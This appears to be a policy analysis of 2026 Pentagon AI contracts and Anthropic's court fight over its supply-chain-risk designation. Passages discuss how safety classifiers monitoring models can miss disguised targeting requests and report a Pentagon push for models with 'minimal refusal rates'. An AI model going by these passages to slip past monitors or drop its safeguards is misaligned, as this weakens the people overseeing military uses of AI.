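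More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

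That is a broad scope for companies that had limits on weapons work. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the contracts cast "some doubt" on the limits the companies say they have set. Her doubt is reasonable, though software can support warfighting without directing a weapon, and the redacted pages may contain restrictions. The documents show that the companies knew from the beginning that they were selling more than an office chatbot.

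All four agreements also have an "information sharing" provision for exchanging data in both directions. The provision evidently did little to show Anthropic how the military used its model, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

"Any lawful use" matters far more on classified networks than on unclassified ones, because classified networks carry the intelligence and planning work that the companies' limits were supposed to address. A source told Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026) that people on unclassified systems would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons.

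xAI agreed to classified use in February 2026, OpenAI followed within days, and Google in late April. Almost nothing is public about xAI's terms. Fortune (2026) describes them, and OpenAI's, as similar to Google's.

Google's terms are known only from press reports. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is allowed "all lawful use" of Gemini. The agreement reportedly has wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the document as giving Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

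Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remains committed to the "consensus" against using AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight. Its wording mentions target selection, which Anthropic's limits leave out. But if Turner is right that the language isn't binding, Google couldn't enforce it.

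In February, Google also limited its military work by leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that declines a project doesn't have to monitor the customer afterwards. Declining works for a purpose-built product such as drone software, but not for a general-purpose model that the Pentagon already has.

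On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). OpenAI's deal was the one it had announced two months earlier, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. An Associated Press story in The Commercial Dispatch reported that one company, which it didn't name, had secured wording in favour of respect for civil liberties and of human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

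In August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude had been due to join too, until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Congress apparently knew little more about the classified agreements than the public did. In a 6 July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that it could use the technology for all lawful operations. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. Until the Pentagon publishes the contracts, comparisons between them depend on leaks, redacted files and what the companies choose to reveal.

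### What OpenAI's weapons clause forbids

OpenAI has revealed the most about its contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published on 28 February, reproduces what the company calls the relevant language. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. It may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval "under the same authorities".

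So the clause prohibits nothing until some other rule requires human control. Suppose the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to direct the drone from the earlier example, which searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them without further approval. OpenAI would have to find such a rule:

1. It could look for a law. Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems but exempts military ones, and it wouldn't govern American forces anyway. Humanitarian law restricts whom the drone may attack, but it has no express rule that a person must control it.
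2. It could look for a regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post whose contributors consulted an expert in national security law, found that only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons in particular.
3. It could turn to that policy. But Directive 3000.09 asks only for "appropriate" human judgment, which, as The Decoder points out, doesn't mean that a person must approve each use of force. The drone could therefore comply.
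4. If OpenAI persuaded a court that the directive does require human control, the Pentagon could change the directive. The title page of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) shows that the deputy secretary approved it and that it replaced the department's own 2012 version. No supplier or legislature has to agree to a new one.

The clause therefore forbids only what Pentagon policy already forbids. It still has some value, because a breach of internal policy also becomes a breach of contract, which could give OpenAI grounds to withdraw. The clause also refers to the directive's testing rules, which are much firmer than the directive's wording on human judgment. *All Lawful Use* concludes that Pentagon policies "don't impose meaningful constraints", which is right about human control but goes too far as a general claim.

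The phrase "for all lawful purposes" would restrict a civilian buyer more than a military one. If a European hospital bought a model on those terms, the AI Act's prohibitions would still limit how it could use the model. A military buyer has far fewer such rules to obey. When a supplier relies on the law to set its limits, the law's exclusion of military uses therefore carries over into the contract.

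### Can the contract freeze the policy?

The fourth step is a real risk. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the new version was due in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the purpose as being to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum was signed, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. A rewrite wouldn't necessarily weaken the directive, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update.

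OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to the present standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if it later relaxes them, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) discussed whether a contract can do this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, two days after OpenAI published the clause.

A contract can refer to a fixed version of a document, but the published wording only partly does so. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI could argue that the date shows both sides meant policy as of that date throughout. The Pentagon could answer that the drafters knew how to fix a version and did so only for testing. Parts of the contract that OpenAI hasn't published might settle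 the matter.

Even a complete freeze would preserve a standard that doesn't require a person to approve an attack, along with the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Congress must get notice of a waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration. But the published clause doesn't give OpenAI a right to be told.

### The surveillance amendment

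OpenAI's limit on surveillance began similarly. The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but tied the ban to a list of existing legal authorities. Critics objected that this left room for mass surveillance. In particular, a ban limited to "private information" didn't stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

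After the backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they agreed on additional language. The two sides had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. The wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March, bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to surveil Americans at home, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

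The amendment is an improvement because it names a forbidden activity, so OpenAI doesn't have to find another rule that forbids it. The sentence still opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing those laws allow. But that argument would be hard to make because the sentence explicitly mentions purchased data, which is often legal to buy.

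The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose analysts use a model to search phone records for foreign agents, and the records include those of thousands of Americans. The Pentagon could say it didn't intend to monitor them. Warren asked whether the eight agreements allow this kind of "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The amendment also doesn't protect foreigners, whom American intelligence agencies monitor as part of their job.

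OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the new surveillance wording in only a few days. They published no similar change to the weapons clause, so it still depends on what law and policy require.

### OpenAI's case for its own safeguards

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical arrangements than on the clause. It says its models will run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. For these reasons, it considers its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract.

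The cloud-only rule is probably the strongest of these. A weapon that has to work when an enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant data centre, so it needs to carry its own software. But a drone with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud and still be autonomous. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but it doesn't make them all impossible, as OpenAI's answer on the subject implies it does. It also doesn't restrict decision-support systems, which can run in a data centre.

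OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor larger ones and can block some actions. A classifier should be able to catch a request to steer a missile. It would have more trouble with a request to rank 40 vehicles by military value, because the text could look the same whether the answer went to an officer or straight to a weapon. With surveillance, it may be unable to tell whether location records are from Americans.

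The company's engineers may learn more. Biddle found that a contract amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's staff work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Staff working beside an officer can see what the officer does with a list of targets. But the amendment describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system, and they may be reluctant to accuse a customer they work with every day. Secrecy rules would also limit whom they could tell.

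OpenAI still appears better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was, if the arrangements work as described. But the published limit on weapons is narrower than the one the company describes. OpenAI says its red line is no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflected that red line. The published clause forbids such use only where some other rule requires human control. OpenAI's engineers and classifiers could enforce the broader promise, but the Pentagon could then object that it had agreed only to the narrower clause.

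### Did OpenAI agree to "minimal refusal rates"?

The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would refuse very few military requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in an updated contract, P00003. It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to this.

The Intercept has good reasons to think so. It asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also told The Intercept that the version with the refusal clause was final.

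OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Evans said the released document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement didn't include it. The Pentagon supports this account. The government's lawyer first confirmed the document, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in Michael's office, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

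Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the February signature shows agreement to a numbered document but doesn't prove which text that document contained. But the lawyer's change of position came at a convenient time for the Pentagon and OpenAI. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the files came from the Pentagon. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the relevant page of the executed contract.

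According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the clause. It had an ordinary reason to do so, because commercial models refuse some requests that are legitimate in government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. An army doctor asking how a nerve agent affects the lungs might have the same problem.

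But a model's refusal is one of the few safeguards that can work when nobody from the company is watching. A general target for fewer refusals could remove useful refusals along with mistaken ones. Google's agreement raises the same concern because it reportedly requires the company to help change its filters at the government's request. Nobody has suggested that Google's wording comes from a rejected draft.

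### How could a supplier enforce a limit?

The three companies whose terms are partly known differ a good deal in what they can do if the Pentagon goes too far:

| Means | Anthropic, before the 2026 dispute | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Bans intentional domestic surveillance; weapons limit depends on law and policy | Wording on both subjects, but no veto |
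| Model refusals | Special models that refuse less often | OpenAI decides | Google must help adjust filters on request |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs classifiers | Not public |
| Hosting | On systems Anthropic can't access | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety software | On classified networks; other details not public |
| Staff | Respond to feedback about a model | Cleared engineers and researchers take part | Not public |
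| Termination | Can't switch off a model already in use | Can end the contract after a breach | Not public |

Anthropic had the strictest written terms but little ability to check or enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit" that the company couldn't enforce technically. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. A monitoring tool in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

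Anthropic's role in deployment ended when it handed over the model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic didn't supervise the tests. Anthropic could not alter a model in use or shut it down. To correct a fault, it had to train a replacement and wait for the Pentagon to adopt it.

This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, where the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. A company can't sabotage a model it can't reach, but it also can't check for breaches of contract. OpenAI's arrangement makes breaches easier to check for, but if its classifiers can block requests on a classified network, OpenAI also has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon apparently accepts this, which suggests that a supplier can have some technical control without becoming an unacceptable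 security risk, at least if the Pentagon trusts it.

It can also be risky for a supplier to ask how its model is used. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in one operation, and the Pentagon later cited the question among its reasons for distrusting the company. Other suppliers may conclude it is safer not to ask.

A company can use termination, seemingly its strongest remedy, only after it learns of a breach, and termination would take time to have any effect. Olson (2026) reports in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Claude was so embedded in Pentagon systems that removing it would take months, and that Central Command used it in strikes on Iran only hours after Trump had told agencies to stop using it. Trump had allowed the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A supplier could therefore hardly expect its own withdrawal to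 stop an operation already under way.

Contract terms can still be useful without technical enforcement. Most officials probably follow the contracts they sign, and a written limit gives a whistleblower or a congressional committee a definite standard for judging conduct. For that purpose, Anthropic's outright bans were better than OpenAI's conditional one. Secrecy reduces this benefit, because few people are allowed to read the terms and compare the Pentagon's conduct with them.

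### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, according to an Amnesty International count reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June, though Hegseth had promised a "thorough probe".

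Nobody has shown that AI contributed to the strike. People suspected it had because Central Command was using Maven, which ran partly on Claude. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reported in March that, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times, outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken American attack. American officials also thought AI was probably not to blame, according to a discussion on Science Friday.

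Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic had no access to information about what part Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He nevertheless said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. In his view, the principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether it followed the principle. In Amodei's partial defence, he could know that Maven's normal procedure requires an officer to approve each strike, even if he didn't know what Claude contributed to this one. But then he was relying on the Pentagon's procedure and had no evidence of his own about the attack. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude",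 which sounds much more certain than he could be, given his lack of access.

Even full access might not have revealed a breach. Anthropic's limit concerns lethal autonomous warfare, so an officer's approval is normally enough to satisfy it. Suppose an investigation found that Claude had read an old record, listed the school as a military building and ranked it highly, and that an officer had then approved the strike. Children would have died because of an error that the software passed on, but the Pentagon would still have complied with Anthropic's terms. The limit sets no standard for the age of the data, the accuracy of the model or the care with which an officer checks its work.

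OpenAI's published clause wouldn't have covered such a case either, because the model would not have directed a weapon independently. Google's reported wording includes target selection, but an officer's approval would probably count as "appropriate human oversight".

The pace of the campaign makes the missing standard for human review more worrying. American forces reportedly struck 13,000 targets by 6 April, or about 340 a day. That rate doesn't show how long each check took, since many officers may have shared the work. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the creation of Project Maven, asked at a Stanford workshop, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" He has warned that adding Claude to Maven could weaken human judgment.

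A contract could at least set a minimum time for review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, though it wants Congress to make the rule law. Five seconds might stop an officer from approving targets by reflex, but it would not be enough time to discover that a building listed as military had become a school.

Anthropic would need to see the Pentagon's investigation to learn whether its model was involved. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he publishes the investigation.

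## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop two limits?

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. In August 2026 a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Anthropic has kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems.

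### From private talks to a public argument

The Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years. During that time, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Pentagon officials recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Amodei and Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms from 4 December until 4 March.

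They also met on 4 December, and the two sides later described that meeting very differently. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated it as an offer to relax the policy. Both descriptions are fair, because a company that will waive its own ban on request is being flexible, but an officer who has to phone that company during a battle could reasonably call it a veto.

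The emails were polite. On 15 January Amodei set out his proposals in detail and wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

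### The question about Venezuela

Michael also objected to the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin's ruling doesn't name the operation, but press reports identified it as the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

Despite the argument over this episode, the two sides agree on part of it. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or ethics.

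A commander might still wonder whether a supplier that asks about one operation will object to the next. The appeals court later gave weight to this worry and described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

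He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

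Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

President Trump announced the ban on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted on X that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

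Agencies with no military role complied within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, the housing finance regulator ended all use of it, and the Treasury removed it from its systems.

The Pentagon prepared its formal justification afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth made the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

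### What each side argued

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The Pentagon didn't publicly dispute this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon's best answer is that it tests every new version of Claude before using it, so it can decide for itself when the model is good enough. But Anthropic trained the model and probably knows more about how it fails.

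The surveillance dispute was about whether existing law is adequate. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Parnell replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in it. If so, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's limit. But the two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". For example, Anthropic might have applied the term to software that combined legally purchased data on millions of people, which a Pentagon lawyer might have considered lawful analysis.

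The Pentagon's argument about operational risk changed during the litigation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. On 17 March he declared in court that this was "reasonably likely". But Anthropic cannot access an installed model, and in his second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers in California were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

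A better version of the argument doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Officers may not know in advance whether a use falls within a contract's limits, or whether the model will refuse a task. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and submitted the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Anthropic replied mainly by citing its record, saying that outside the talks over its restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

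Hegseth and Trump cared most about who commands the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and both men said those decisions belonged to the president. Anthropic agreed that it had no say over operations and claimed only the right to decide what it sold. That distinction is sound if the customer can easily buy elsewhere, but less reassuring to one like the Pentagon, which needed months to remove the product.

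### Why Judge Lin set one designation aside

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation, which the Pentagon had made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for its higher risk level. The timing also mattered, because officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the argument had become public.

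The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin didn't believe this, since the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. She also noted that the government's lawyers now said they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. On that reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

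Lin made several other findings:

- Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded this and didn't defend the order.
- Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Congress wrote that law for covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.
- The Pentagon skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered. The rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.
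- The designation was arbitrary, and the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.
- Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, under the constitutional right to due process.
- The Pentagon and eight other agencies acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off. Lin ruled for five more, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on this claim because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision.

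Anthropic lost its broader argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also did not order anyone to buy Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Under Lin's ruling, the government can still respond in the ordinary way to a supplier whose terms it dislikes, by no longer buying from it. The Pentagon argued that Claude could still end up in its subcontractors' products. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum and that normal procurement rules seemed able to handle it.

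### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

The second designation rested on a 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Three judges refused on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

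At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed worried about the technology itself. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. That argument would count against every large language model, including those the Pentagon has bought from Anthropic's competitors. In California, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

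Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law, and gave three reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.
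- The argument over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from one such refusal, the 2025 case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because it involved only the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to object. The 2018 law normally requires notice before a designation, but allows a delay for an urgent national security interest.

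None of the majority's three reasons involves bad faith by Anthropic. In its later petition, the company objected that the ruling gives officials power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The wording of the law partly supports the majority. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on this list, so a restriction that a supplier openly builds into its model could count as manipulation under the law even if the supplier means well.

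Critics of the ruling can answer that "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, so it should cover only similar conduct. On the majority's reading, almost any safeguard that stops a model from obeying a user might count as manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite reading.

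Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach", according to the legal news service MLex (Whitford, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That should almost certainly read "did not", because the majority upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic met the definition. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but party doesn't fully explain the split, because another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

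### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
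| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology products that the law covers |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin's ruling relies heavily on the word "adversary." She found it implausible that a company became a potential adversary of the United States by insisting on a contract term. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to call Anthropic an adversary, because the 2018 law doesn't use that word in its definition.

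The courts also have no authority over each other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government challenged her March injunction. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The Ninth Circuit could still disagree with Lin, the D.C. Circuit, or both.

The combined result is narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced in February. Suppose a company makes parts for both military jets and airliners. Under Hegseth's post, it could not have used Claude at all. Under the designation that survived, the Pentagon can forbid it to use Claude in its work on the jets but not on the airliners. A cautious company might still drop Claude everywhere. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to do so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

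The two courts' outcomes are compatible, but they disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to a rejected contract term. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's account, because Hegseth explicitly tied the designation to that term two days before Amodei's public refusal. The angry posts, the hurried memorandum and the order to contractors support Lin's account. That order went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to keep Claude out of its own systems. The Pentagon could easily have had both motives. Lin had more reason to find retaliation because she was also judging the two social media orders, the most openly punitive part of the record.

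### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had already backed Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening the definition of a supply chain risk and creating uncertainty for contractors.

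By 20 November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts refuse most requests for full-court review. The September ruling stands until the court decides.

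### The removal of Claude and the cost to Anthropic

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was therefore the start of September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began the removal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time.

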